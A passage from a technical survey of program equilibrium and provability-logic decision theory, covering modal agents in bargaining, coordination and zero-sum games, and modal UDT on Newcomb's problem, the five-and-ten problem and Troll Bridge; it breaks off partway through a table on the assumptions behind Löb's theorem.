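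Five programs with thresholds of 4 form one too in the public goods game. Outsiders contribute only if everyone does, so a coalition that breaks away benefits only from its own members' contributions. Its members average at most 1.6 in a coalition of four and less in smaller ones, so at least one of them gets less than the 2 that full cooperation gives. All five together cannot average more than 2 either. With thresholds of 3, even a single program can gain by breaking away.

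This protection depends on the payoffs, because the most a threshold program can do to a coalition is stop contributing. When Reischmann dropped the assumption that every contribution is worth the same, some coalitions could gain by contributing less even if everyone else then contributed nothing. The outcomes that last in his model, if any exist, are those where every coalition that deviates leaves at least one of its members strictly worse off. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) instead changes the payoffs, through contracts that players make before the game. In the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, these contracts make joint cooperation a strong Nash equilibrium without any proofs about programs.

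In some games, no choice of modal agents can prevent a coalition from gaining. The post on modal combat gives the example of three pirates who divide treasure by majority vote, where any two can always agree to take the third's share.

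## Games with many actions, bargaining and zero-sum games

The players in a public goods game may disagree about how much free riding to put up with, but they agree on which action counts as cooperating. In other games they disagree about that too. Suppose two players each choose A or B and get nothing unless they choose the same. Row does better if both play A, and Column does better if both play B:

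| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

(A, A) and (B, B) are both Nash equilibria, because neither player would gain by switching alone. Each is the best outcome for a different player, and the game gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Searching for the favourite outcome first

One analogue of FairBot for this game is A-first, a program that plays A if PA proves that its opponent plays A, and otherwise plays B. B-first is the same program with A and B swapped. Two A-first programs satisfy the same equations as two FairBots, with "plays A" in place of "cooperates", so both play A. Likewise, two B-first programs both play B.

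Now suppose Row submits A-first and Column submits B-first, so each program searches for a proof that the other player will play its own player's favourite. Let r be "Row plays A" and c be "Column plays A". Then r ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬r, which are the equations for FairBot against CUPOD. Both searches fail, as they do in that match, so Row plays B, Column's favourite, and Column plays A, Row's favourite. Both get 0. If Row submits B-first and Column submits A-first, both searches fail again, each program plays its own player's favourite, and both get 0.

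The four pairs of programs therefore have the same payoffs as the four pairs of actions, so choosing between A-first and B-first is the same as playing the original game. In their list of open problems, Barasz and colleagues make the general point that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, but that these analogues give no insight into how to resolve it. This reduction helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome is worth agreeing on, but not in this game.

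Longer lists of acceptable outcomes don't help by themselves. Suppose the players also have a third action, "decline", which gives both of them 0. (With more than two actions, a modal agent needs one formula for each, and GL must prove that exactly one of them holds.) Row's program plays A if PA proves that Column plays A, otherwise plays B if PA+1 proves that Column plays B, and otherwise declines. Column's program looks for B in PA and then A in PA+1. At level 0 Row plays A and Column plays B, at level 1 they swap, and from level 2 on both decline. Each would have accepted either outcome, but they fail to coordinate because they look for the same outcome in different proof systems.

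If both programs look for A in PA and for B in PA+1, both play A. But then Column can gain by deleting A from its list, because the programs will settle on B and Column will get 2 instead of 1. Row can delete B for the same reason, and if both players do this, both programs decline. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024), this kind of failure is a particular danger in bargaining problems, where each player may act out a different efficient agreement. (An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off.)

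### Accepting less without rewarding the other side

A program that refuses every deal except its favourite will often end up with nothing, while one that accepts any deal will get the worst deal its opponent can offer. Yudkowsky proposed a middle course in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An opponent could offer to cooperate in only three of the rounds, which would give the program 9 and the opponent 14. The program would do better with 9 than with 8, but if opponents can read its code and see that it accepts this offer, they will never offer it anything better.

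Now suppose the opponent honestly believes that 11 and 13 would be fair. If the program accepts that split, it gives others a reason to adopt similar beliefs. Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like 10 and 11 instead. The opponent then gets less than the 12 it would get from the equal split, so it gains nothing from its different idea of fairness. Both players still get more than 8. In general, a player can accept an unfair bargain as long as the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one.

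Stuart Armstrong replied that each player could get what the *other* considers its fair share, here 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. A player's own idea of fairness then has no effect on its own payoff. Other readers saw this as a weakness, because a player could make extreme demands out of spite, or as a threat, without lowering its own payoff. Yudkowsky also worried about populations that include a few pushovers. If excessive demands don't reduce a player's payoff against everyone else, each player gains by making the demands that pushovers accept, and when two such players meet, they destroy a great deal of value. He therefore wanted each step away from the fair point to reduce the other side's payoff by enough to outweigh what it could gain from the pushovers.

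Yudkowsky doesn't specify which split is fair; he assumes a "magical" solution to that problem and asks only how to use it. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. Rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't change which deal it selects. Other theorists define fairness differently, so two well-designed programs may still differ on which split is fair.

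### Bargaining by proof

When LaVictoire announced the 2014 paper on LessWrong, he warned that bargaining games pose many further challenges. In 2015 he turned Yudkowsky's idea into a modal agent. For simplicity, he used the version without the extra penalty. Each agent has its own idea of the fair outcome and accepts any deal that gives its opponent no more than that outcome would.

In the coordination game, let a deal be a lottery over (A, A), (B, B) and declining, decided by a random source that both programs can read. Suppose Column considers a coin flip between (A, A) and (B, B) fair, which gives each player 1.5, while Row insists that (A, A) is fair. Row's program accepts only deals that give Column at most 1, and Column's program accepts only deals that give Row at most 1.5. The best deal that both accept gives Row 1.5 and Column 1. They can reach it by playing (A, A) with probability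 2/3 and (B, B) with probability 1/6, and declining otherwise.

| Row's fair outcome | Column's fair outcome | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Row gets 1.5 in both of the first two cases, so if Row insists on its favourite, Column loses 0.5 and Row gains nothing. When both insist, each gets 1, which is less than they get from the coin flip but more than the 0 they would get if negotiations broke down.

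The programs still have to find this deal by proof. LaVictoire limits them to a finite grid of deals, whose coordinates are the payoffs of the efficient outcomes in the original game. Here the grid contains (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1) and the fallback (0, 0). Including the coin flip would require a finer grid. Benja Fallenstein suggested giving the programs a shared order of deals, so that they look for the same deal in the same proof system. Deals more grid lines away from the fallback come earlier in the order. A program looks for agreement on deal number N only in PA+N, and skips any deal it would not accept.

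Suppose that both players insist on their favourites, and that a deal goes ahead if both programs name it. With the order (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1), their rules are:

- **Row** names (2, 1) if PA+1 proves that Column does. Failing that, it names (1, 1) if PA+3 proves that Column does. Otherwise it declines.
- **Column** names (1, 2) if PA+2 proves that Row does. Failing that, it names (1, 1) if PA+3 proves that Row does. Otherwise it declines.

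In the level calculation, "PA+N proves φ" is true at level n if φ holds at every level from N to n−1, so it is automatically true at levels up to and including N.

| Level | Row names | Column names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Row's search for (2, 1) fails at level 2 because Column didn't name that deal at level 1. Column's search for (1, 2) fails one level later. Both programs then name (1, 1), and each keeps naming it because the other does.

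The same argument works for longer lists. Let deal N be the first that both programs accept. For every earlier deal, at least one program never names it, so the other's search for it has failed by level N. The search for deal N cannot have failed yet, so both programs name it from level N onward. The order also ensures that deal N is the best common deal. The best common deal gives each player the most that the other will allow, so any other deal at least as many grid lines out gives one player too much.

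These agents reach a deal without having the same idea of fairness, but they must work from the same payoffs, grid, order, fallback and source of randomness. LaVictoire assumes that the game has a single Nash equilibrium, which serves as the fallback. The coordination game has several, so its players would also have to agree on a fallback. He was willing to treat a natural order on the deals as a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out, but he did not want to assume that the programs know each other's ideas of fairness in advance, since two FairBots need no such preparation.

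The design also assumes that each player's idea of fairness favours that player. If Row considers (1, 2) fair and Column considers (2, 1) fair, each program accepts every deal on the grid, and the order determines who gets 2. The players then have a reason to fight over the order. Under one proposed repair, a program accepts only deals that give neither player more than that program's fair point does. This removes the conflict but leaves the two generous players with (1, 1). In the extreme case, two people who each offer the other a whole dollar both end up with nothing.

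LaVictoire later thought that programs might not need to check deals in a shared order if each checked its own very long random sequence, drawn mostly from the deals its player likes best. The first deal that both programs check at the same step would then probably be close to the one Yudkowsky's rule selects. This still requires that each action fit only one deal, so that a proof of the opponent's action also shows which deal that action belongs to.

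Yudkowsky's original construction extends to more players by giving each player the smallest share that any of the others considers fair for it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 forum post, generalises his idea in another way, by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. *Safe Pareto Improvements* describes programs that are willing to renegotiate when their first demands conflict. If all players use such programs, each gets at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the coordination game, this guarantees each player a payoff of 1, which is what LaVictoire's agents get when both insist on their favourites.

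### Matching pennies has no equilibrium

Unlike bargainers, who have at least some common interest, the players in matching pennies have none. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. When people play without seeing each other's reasoning, both can choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Each then wins half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

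Alex Mennen proved in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* that this equilibrium no longer exists when players submit modal agents. Whatever probabilities one player uses to choose an agent at random, the other can choose an agent that wins with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof uses a program called PerseveranceBot. At each level of the calculation, it plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's action one level earlier. Suppose that Player 1 submits a program that plays heads if PA proves that Player 2 plays heads, and tails otherwise. Player 2 submits PerseveranceBot, which we let start with heads:

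| Level | □(Player 2 plays heads) | Player 1 | PerseveranceBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | heads | heads |
| 1 | true | heads | tails |
| 2 | false | tails | tails |
| 3 | false | tails | heads |
| 4 | false | tails | heads |

Player 1's program settles on tails at level 2. PerseveranceBot settles on heads one level later and wins. The general argument has four steps:

1. **Every modal agent settles, whatever its opponent does.** As in any level calculation, each of its boxes can change only once. PerseveranceBot therefore beats every modal agent.
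2. **A modal agent can copy PerseveranceBot up to any chosen level.** PerseveranceBot itself is not modal, because it never stops reacting. But a modal formula can pick out any particular level, so for each N there is a modal agent that behaves like PerseveranceBot up to level N and then repeats its last action forever.
3. **One such agent beats any finite set of opponents.** Choose N so large that PerseveranceBot's matches against all of them, and against any third parties they consult, have settled by level N. The copy then behaves exactly as PerseveranceBot would, so it wins.
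4. **A random choice of agent offers no protection.** There are only as many modal agents as there are whole numbers, so any probability distribution over them puts at least 99% of its weight on some finite set. The other player can beat that whole set, and the same is true for 99.9% or any other figure below 100%.

In an equilibrium each player would have to win with probability 1, since otherwise it could do better by switching. They can't both do that, so there is no equilibrium.

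Between two of these copies, the one that keeps reacting longer wins. The contest resembles the Largest Integer game in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008), where two players each name an integer and the larger one wins $100. That game has no equilibrium either, because the other player can always name an integer that is almost certain to be larger. Fortnow restores an equilibrium by making payoffs shrink with the time a program takes to run. The modal framework has no such discount, so nothing stops a player from choosing a larger N.

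Randomising over programs fails because the opponent's program can read whichever program was drawn. Mennen therefore also defined agents that output probabilities, choosing among finitely many mixed strategies according to what they can prove about the other players' probabilities. Every finite game with suitable payoffs then has an equilibrium, because each player can submit an agent that plays that player's strategy from an ordinary Nash equilibrium whatever its opponents do. In matching pennies, that agent plays heads with probability one half.

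Agents can use Löb's theorem to improve on such equilibria. If some other combination of mixed strategies is better for everyone, each agent can adopt its part when it proves that all the others do, and otherwise act as before. But Mennen also considered a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who exploits a cooperator gets more than two cooperators get between them. The players would do best to choose at random which of them exploits the other. He found an equilibrium that achieves this, but it uses agents of unlimited rank, which test their opponents against ever longer chains of third parties. He proved that no equilibrium with a limit on rank is Pareto optimal in this game, even if the agents can output probabilities. Whether every game has a Pareto optimal equilibrium between such agents remained open. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later forum post on bargaining between learning agents,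 calls the results about modal agents very limited in scope because they concern agents crafted for specific games, not general reasoners.

### What other programs can achieve

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare source code can support far more outcomes, including any combination of mixed strategies that gives each player at least its minimax value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. Game theorists call this result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games.

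All players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and the strategies the others would use to punish each player for deviating. The program compares the submitted texts. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome, and if one player's text differs, it punishes that player. In matching pennies, the agreed outcome can be that both players choose at random. Because Tennenholtz's programs output probabilities, an opponent who reads the code learns only that heads and tails are equally likely.

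In the coordination game, the theorem covers each player's favourite outcome but not a coin flip between the two. Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, so they sometimes choose different actions. The highest equal payoff they can get this way is 0.75 each, half of what the coin flip gives.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, removed this limit for two players. Their devices settle the lottery without an outside source of randomness. In a game like this one, each player submits a number, 1 or 2, along with a contract: if the numbers match, they play one player's favourite, and if not, the other's. A player who picks its number at random makes the two outcomes equally likely, whatever the other player does. In the general construction, each device contains three things:

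- a description of the lottery the player wants to use;
- a random number between 0 and 1;
- a fallback action, drawn at random from the strategy that holds the opponent to its minimax value.

If the two descriptions agree, the devices add the random numbers, drop the whole-number part and use the result to pick the outcome. Otherwise each plays its fallback action. A player who asks for a different lottery gets at most its minimax value. Either player can also opt out and play an ordinary action that the other's device cannot see.

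A device in this construction cannot base its response on the other device's fallback action. PerseveranceBot wins at matching pennies because it can respond to everything its opponent does, including the opponent's random choices. Kalai and colleagues keep that randomness useful by limiting what devices can respond to. They leave open where devices with such convenient limits would come from.

Tennenholtz's programs are more fragile because, as Cooper and colleagues note, his proof relies on comparing source code, as CliqueBot does. Löb's theorem can support some of the same outcomes without this comparison. Suppose two players agree on a pair of actions. Each submits a program that plays its part if PA proves that the other does, and otherwise punishes the opponent with the single action that minimizes the opponent's best possible payoff. By the argument for two FairBots, both play their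 parts, even if different people wrote the programs. If PA is sound and the agreed outcome gives each player at least as much as it could get against the other's punishment, neither can gain by switching programs.

All these constructions start from an outcome that the players have already chosen. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking to each other, but even non-binding talk makes it fairly likely. The folk theorem itself doesn't determine which contract they should sign.

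## Problems with one agent and a predictor or environment

In some decision problems, the agent faces a predictor that acts on a forecast of its choice, or an environment that determines what each action leads to, rather than another player with its own goals. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000, and the second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is reliable, agents that take only the second box get $1,000,000, while agents that take both get $1,000. Yet the predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, so taking both seems to earn an extra $1,000 whatever the second box holds.

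### Newcomb's problem as equations

Let a be "the agent takes only the second box" (it one-boxes) and f "the second box is full". There are four conceivable outcomes:

| Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | ¬a ∧ f |
| $1,000,000 | a ∧ f |
| $1,000 | ¬a ∧ ¬f |
| $0 | a ∧ ¬f |

The predictor's method determines the equation for f. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a 2011 post by Slepnev, the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the box if the program one-boxes, so f ↔ a. If the predictor instead fills the box when it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, then f ↔ □a, which is FairBot's equation with one-boxing in place of cooperation.

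If the predictor runs the agent, the agent can't also run the predictor, or neither would finish. The agent therefore reasons about its environment by proof. The environment's formulas may contain the agent's action outside the provability operator □, but the agent's formulas may refer to the environment only inside a □. Substituting the environment's formulas into the agent's leaves every action inside a □, so there is still exactly one solution.

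### Modal UDT

Slepnev's agent was an attempt to formalise updateless decision theory (UDT), an informal proposal that an agent should consider what would follow, everywhere in the world, from its program giving each possible output. The version written in provability logic is called modal UDT. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in a fixed order. The agent takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If there is no such proof for any outcome and action, it takes a default action. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski prefers the name "proof-based decision theory" because the updateless part plays little role.

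Suppose the agent faces the predictor that runs its code, and considers one-boxing before two-boxing. Its first three searches are:

1. **"One-boxing gives $1,001,000."** Nobody can get this outcome when f ↔ a, so the sentence is equivalent to ¬a. If PA proves it, the agent one-boxes.
2. **"Two-boxing gives $1,001,000."** This is equivalent to a. If PA proves it, the agent two-boxes.
3. **"One-boxing gives $1,000,000."** This follows from f ↔ a, so the search always succeeds and the agent one-boxes.

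The agent's equation is therefore a ↔ □¬a ∨ ¬□a, and the level calculation gives its choice:

| Level | □¬a | □a | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | one-boxes |
| 1 | false | true | two-boxes |
| 2 | false | false | one-boxes |
| 3 | false | false | one-boxes |

The agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

The first two searches look perverse because they make the agent take any action that PA proves it will not take. Slepnev's 2011 agent did this as an explicit first step, known as the chicken rule. Vladimir Nesov, who developed the model with Slepnev, had worked out the rule in April of that year. If PA is sound, the agent never applies the rule, because no such proof exists in PA.

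Suppose that, instead of following the rule, an agent never takes action a when PA proves that it won't, and that PA can verify this from the agent's code. Then PA ⊢ □¬a→¬a, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ ¬a, so the agent never takes a, however high its payoff. The rule also stops PA from proving two different payoffs for one action. If PA proved that one-boxing gives both $42 and $1,000,000, it would also prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, so PA would have proved something false.

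### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The choice is easy, but an agent that compares its actions by proof can get it wrong. Let s be the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". The agent takes the five if PA proves s, and otherwise takes the ten. PA proves each of these lines:

1. □s → the agent takes the five, by its rule.
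2. The agent takes the five → s, because the five is worth $5 and the "if" part about the ten is false.
3. □s → s, from lines 1 and 2.
4. s, by Löb's theorem from line 3.

So the agent takes the five. The sentence s is true, but only because the agent acts on the proof of it. Since the ten is worth $10, s holds exactly when the agent takes the five. If v is "the agent takes the five", the agent's equation is v ↔ □v, which makes v a Henkin sentence, just as cooperation is when FairBot meets its copy. The 2022 post *Pitfalls with proofs* discusses a variant in which the sentence to be proved is that the agent takes a certain action when presented with that same proof.

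A deterministic program can take only one action, so asking what another action would have led to means reasoning from a logical impossibility. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such questions counterpossibles and argue that a satisfactory decision theory needs a way to answer them.

Modal UDT avoids the question in this case by looking for the best outcome first. PA proves from the environment's code that taking the ten gives $10, so the agent takes it without checking whether some proof assigns the ten a payoff of $0. If the agent considers the five before the ten, it first looks for a proof that taking the five gives $10, which would amount to a proof that it takes the ten. Its equation is then t ↔ ¬□t, where t is "the agent takes the ten". It takes the five at level 0 and the ten at every later level.

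Other proposed repairs are ways to tell genuine conditionals from spurious ones. One reader of Slepnev's post suggested discarding a conditional "if P then Q" whenever PA has a shorter proof that P is false. Slepnev replied that he could lead such an agent into new Löbian traps by adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. A guarantee of good behaviour would therefore depend on how the system lists its proofs. The chicken rule does not depend on such details, and people keep rediscovering it. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* proposed the same idea in 2023, before Nesov pointed out that it already had a name.

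### What the optimality theorem covers

Benja Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does as well as any agent could on a large class of problems, provided that its proof system is strong enough. The result is a modal version of one that Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had obtained for proofs of limited length. It covers provably extensional problems, meaning that for any two agents, GL proves that if they take the same action, they get the same outcome. This is one way to formalize the idea of a fair problem, which rewards an agent for what it does and not for how it decides.

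A problem certainly qualifies if its formulas mention the agent's action only outside □. Newcomb's problem meets this condition with f ↔ a, but not with f ↔ □a. Consider one agent that always one-boxes and another that one-boxes if PA is consistent. Both one-box, but PA can prove this only for the first, so a predictor that relies on proofs in PA leaves the second agent's box empty.

For a provably extensional problem, let j be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i be an action that leads to it. The proof has three steps:

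1. "Action i leads to outcome j" is a true sentence with no free variables, so its value settles at some level, and PA+n proves it once n is large enough.
2. Since the problem is provably extensional, PA+n also proves "if I take action i, I get outcome j". The agent's search therefore stops there at the latest.
3. If the search stops earlier, PA+n has proved that some action gives an outcome at least as good as j. The agent takes that action and, because PA+n is sound, gets that outcome.

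Spurious proofs do no harm in step 3. The agent takes the action named in the "if" part of the statement it has proved, which makes that part true. Since the proof system is sound, the outcome in the "then" part follows.

Fallenstein's original version gave the agent a true list of what each action leads to as an extra axiom, which may seem like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* needs less. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival decision theory if its proof system can prove what the rival does on the problem and what outcome the rival gets. Step 1 relies on a further simplification that, according to a comment there, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff had found. A strong enough consistency axiom settles every question that can arise, so the agent doesn't need special axioms for each problem.

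PA alone is sometimes too weak. Suppose the first of two actions wins a prize if PA is consistent, and the second wins it if PA is inconsistent. An agent that uses PA+1 proves that the first action wins, and takes it. An agent that uses PA and considers the first action first can't prove that either action wins. It can prove only that if it takes the second action, it loses, because if PA were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed and the agent would take the first action. Since it has proved nothing better, it takes the second action and loses.

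### Evil problems

The theorem allows the required n to vary from problem to problem, and no single n works for all of them. The argument for this goes back to *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post about an earlier relative of UDT, and Fallenstein later restated it in provability logic. Every modal decision theory T has an "evil" problem, in which the outcome depends on what T would do when facing this same problem. An agent that does the same as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that does anything else gets the best one. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a rule as simple as "always take the other action" gets the best.

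The problem is provably extensional, and so counts as fair, because the agent's own action appears in it only outside boxes and T's action is a fixed fact about the environment.

When there are two actions and T is modal UDT with PA, T's action b satisfies b ↔ □¬b ∨ ¬□b. This is the equation from Newcomb's problem, so T takes its first action from level 2 on. PA+2 proves this, so an agent that uses PA+2 can take the second action and get the best outcome. That agent has its own evil problem, as does every stronger version.

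One reply is that the winning agent isn't wiser than T. It only has the answer to a computation chosen to be slightly too hard for T, and T would do as well if told the answer. Fallenstein also distinguished two ways of asking whether an agent could have done better. One is to replace T with a different agent, which improves the outcome. The other is to suppose that T itself had chosen differently. By that standard T loses nothing, because the problem would have computed the different choice and T would still have matched it.

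### Predictors that rely on proof

Problems that put the agent's action inside a □ fall outside the theorem, and for some of them no modal decision theory does well. LaVictoire and Herreshoff gave two simple examples in which the agent chooses between a and ¬a. The first problem gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes a, and the second gives it if PA proves that the agent takes ¬a. In each problem, an agent that always takes the action named in the condition succeeds.

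No modal decision theory succeeds in both problems. The obstacle is level 0, as it was for the version of PrudentBot that used PA for both of its conditions. The agent takes the same action at level 0 in both problems, and anything PA proves must hold at that level. If that action is a, PA cannot prove that the agent takes ¬a in the second problem. If it is ¬a, the agent fails in the first.

Newcomb's problem with f ↔ □a shows what goes wrong for modal UDT in particular. Let two-boxing be the default:

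| Level | Second box (□a) | First search that succeeds | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one-boxing gives $1,001,000 | one-boxes |
| 1 | full | two-boxing gives $1,001,000 | two-boxes |
| 2 | empty | two-boxing gives $1,001,000 | two-boxes |
| 3 | empty | one-boxing gives $1,000,000 | one-boxes |
| 4 | empty | none | two-boxes |
| 5 | empty | none | two-boxes |

The agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. At level 1 it tries for the largest prize, and this alone prevents PA from proving that the agent one-boxes. Changing the default to one-boxing makes things worse, because the box stays empty and the agent gets nothing.

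An agent that follows FairBot's rule, one-boxing if PA proves that the second box is full, gets $1,000,000 because it and the predictor then satisfy the same equations as two FairBots. The agent never checks whether it could get $1,001,000. According to a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post, Löbian cooperation works because it singles out one outcome in advance. Here the designer has to choose $1,000,000 as the outcome to prove, while modal UDT was supposed to find the best outcome by itself.

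### Agent simulates predictor

Greater computing power can also hurt an agent. Gary Drescher raised this possibility in 2010, and Slepnev published a formal version the following year under the name "agent simulates predictor". Suppose the predictor has limited computing time and the agent has enough to work out everything the predictor does, including whether it fills the box. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, so the agent two-boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent's whole computation, so it leaves the box empty.

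*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases in which one side has stronger axioms and the other can search further. The stronger system is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which proves that PA is sound.

| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent trusts predictor** | all proofs in PA | proofs in ZFC up to length N | one-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
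| **Agent simulates predictor** | proofs in ZFC up to length N | all proofs in PA | two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

In the first case the agent's program halts after a limited number of steps, so PA can prove what it does by tracing the computation. ZFC proves that what PA proves about this is true, so ZFC has a short proof that the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. For the agent, the equation is again f ↔ a, so the agent one-boxes.

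In the second case, the predictor's search is limited enough that PA can prove its result, and so prove whether the box is full. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing gives $1,001,000, so the agent two-boxes. If it is empty, the best outcome PA can prove is $1,000 from two-boxing, so the agent also two-boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes either way, so the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles* obtains the same two results without limiting proof length, by giving one side stronger axioms and the other a more powerful oracle.

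A comment on the first of these posts raises the possibility that the agent may be right not to rely on the prediction, because the agent reasons in PA, which does not prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing gives $0 and does not prove that it gives $1,000,000.

One proposed repair is for the agent to decide before it has reasoned long enough to work out the prediction. If the agent's short search leads it to one-box, the predictor can then prove that it will. The drawback is that the designer must decide how much reasoning is too much, and the answer depends on the predictor.

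Another attempt is "escalating" modal UDT, which uses PA+1 for its first proof search, PA+2 for its second, and so on, so that later searches can take account of the failure of earlier ones. LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor with a proof system stronger than any of these could always predict such an agent, and that the agent would then do well against it. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts. Even when the prediction succeeds, an agent that always takes the same action does better in at least one environment.

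### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, an agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay put for 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The results are due to Sam Eisenstat, and Demski's post gives the standard account of them. Eisenstat's example first appeared, without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, as an objection to another proposed repair, in which the agent judges what an action would lead to by the lengths of the relevant proofs.

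Let c be "the agent crosses". Modal UDT with PA, considering crossing first, behaves as follows:

| Level | □⊥ | □(c → payoff 10) | □c | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | crosses |
| 1 | false | false | true | stays |
| 2 | false | false | false | stays |
| 3 | false | false | false | stays |

The agent crosses only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. The statement "If the agent crosses, the payoff is −10" therefore holds at every level, and PA proves it. As a result, the agent does not cross, even though PA is consistent and the bridge would have held.

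In this problem, the agent's action appears only outside boxes, so the optimality theorem applies. An agent that uses PA+1 proves that crossing is safe, crosses, and gets 10. But if the troll checks whether PA+1 is consistent, this agent doesn't cross either. As with the evil problems, for every system in the sequence there is a troll that defeats the agent using it.

Demski accepts that an agent which acts only on proof has reason not to cross, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would blow up, which treats the agent's own choice as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent. One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is good, which it could do only if its proof system were inconsistent, so it should not cross. Demski compared this to a chess player who rejects a winning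 queen sacrifice on the grounds that only bad players endanger their queen, and bad players would then fail to win. After a long exchange, he conceded that the proof-based agent might be more like a sensible player than the one in his comparison.

His stronger case concerns an agent that weighs probabilities. This agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and probability one to anything its logic proves. It crosses if it gives crossing probability zero (a form of the chicken rule), stays if it gives staying probability zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let b be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent's logic proves:

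1. If □b and the agent crosses, it crosses because of the chicken rule, since its expected payoff from crossing is −10 and staying gives 0.
2. If it crosses because of the chicken rule, the troll blows up the bridge.
3. □b → b, from lines 1 and 2.
4. b, by Löb's theorem from line 3.

The agent is now certain that crossing is bad, so it does not cross. The argument still works if an explosion means a loss of only 0.000001, which any sensible gambler would risk for a chance at 10. Nobody can defend this agent by saying it needs a proof of safety, because it was built to take risks.

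Experience doesn't reliably help either. An agent can explore by sometimes crossing at random, but Demski's troll treats random exploration as another bad reason to cross and blows up the bridge. Demski reports that an agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating them as reasoning proceeds, may cross safely many times, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that learns from rewards without any logical reasoning. If such an agent starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it keeps crossing and getting the reward.

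Demski describes the result as a catch-22. The chicken rule keeps agents from acting on spurious proofs in ordinary problems such as the five-and-ten problem, but agents that follow it are misled by the proof in Troll Bridge. He thinks the rule should not be dropped without a replacement, since spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. The remaining options are to find a full theory of what each action would lead to, or to accept that some problems are too hard.

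A designer with a new one-agent problem can check where the agent's action appears in the equations. If it appears only outside boxes, modal UDT solves the problem with PA+n for some large enough n, although finding that n requires analyzing the problem. If the action appears inside a box, so that the environment responds to what it can prove about the agent, there is no such general guarantee. A FairBot-like rule may still work, as it does against the predictor with f ↔ □a, but the designer must choose which outcome the rule aims for.

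## What the proof system must satisfy

The agents so far have reasoned in PA or in a stronger system built on it. A designer might prefer a weaker system because it assumes less, and the agent might meet opponents that use a different system. Whether cooperation still holds in these cases depends on which properties of PA the arguments rely on.

### Four assumptions behind Löb's theorem

The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence and the three conditions that connect provability with □:

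| Assumption | What it provides | Lines of the proof | Does Payor's lemma use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-reference:** some sentence ψ satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ→φ) | a sentence about its own provability | 1 | no |
| **Necessitation:** if φ is provable, so is □φ | every actual proof yields a proof that it exists | 3, 11 | yes |
| **Distribution:** □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ) | the system can reason about joining proofs together | 4, 5 | only a weaker form |
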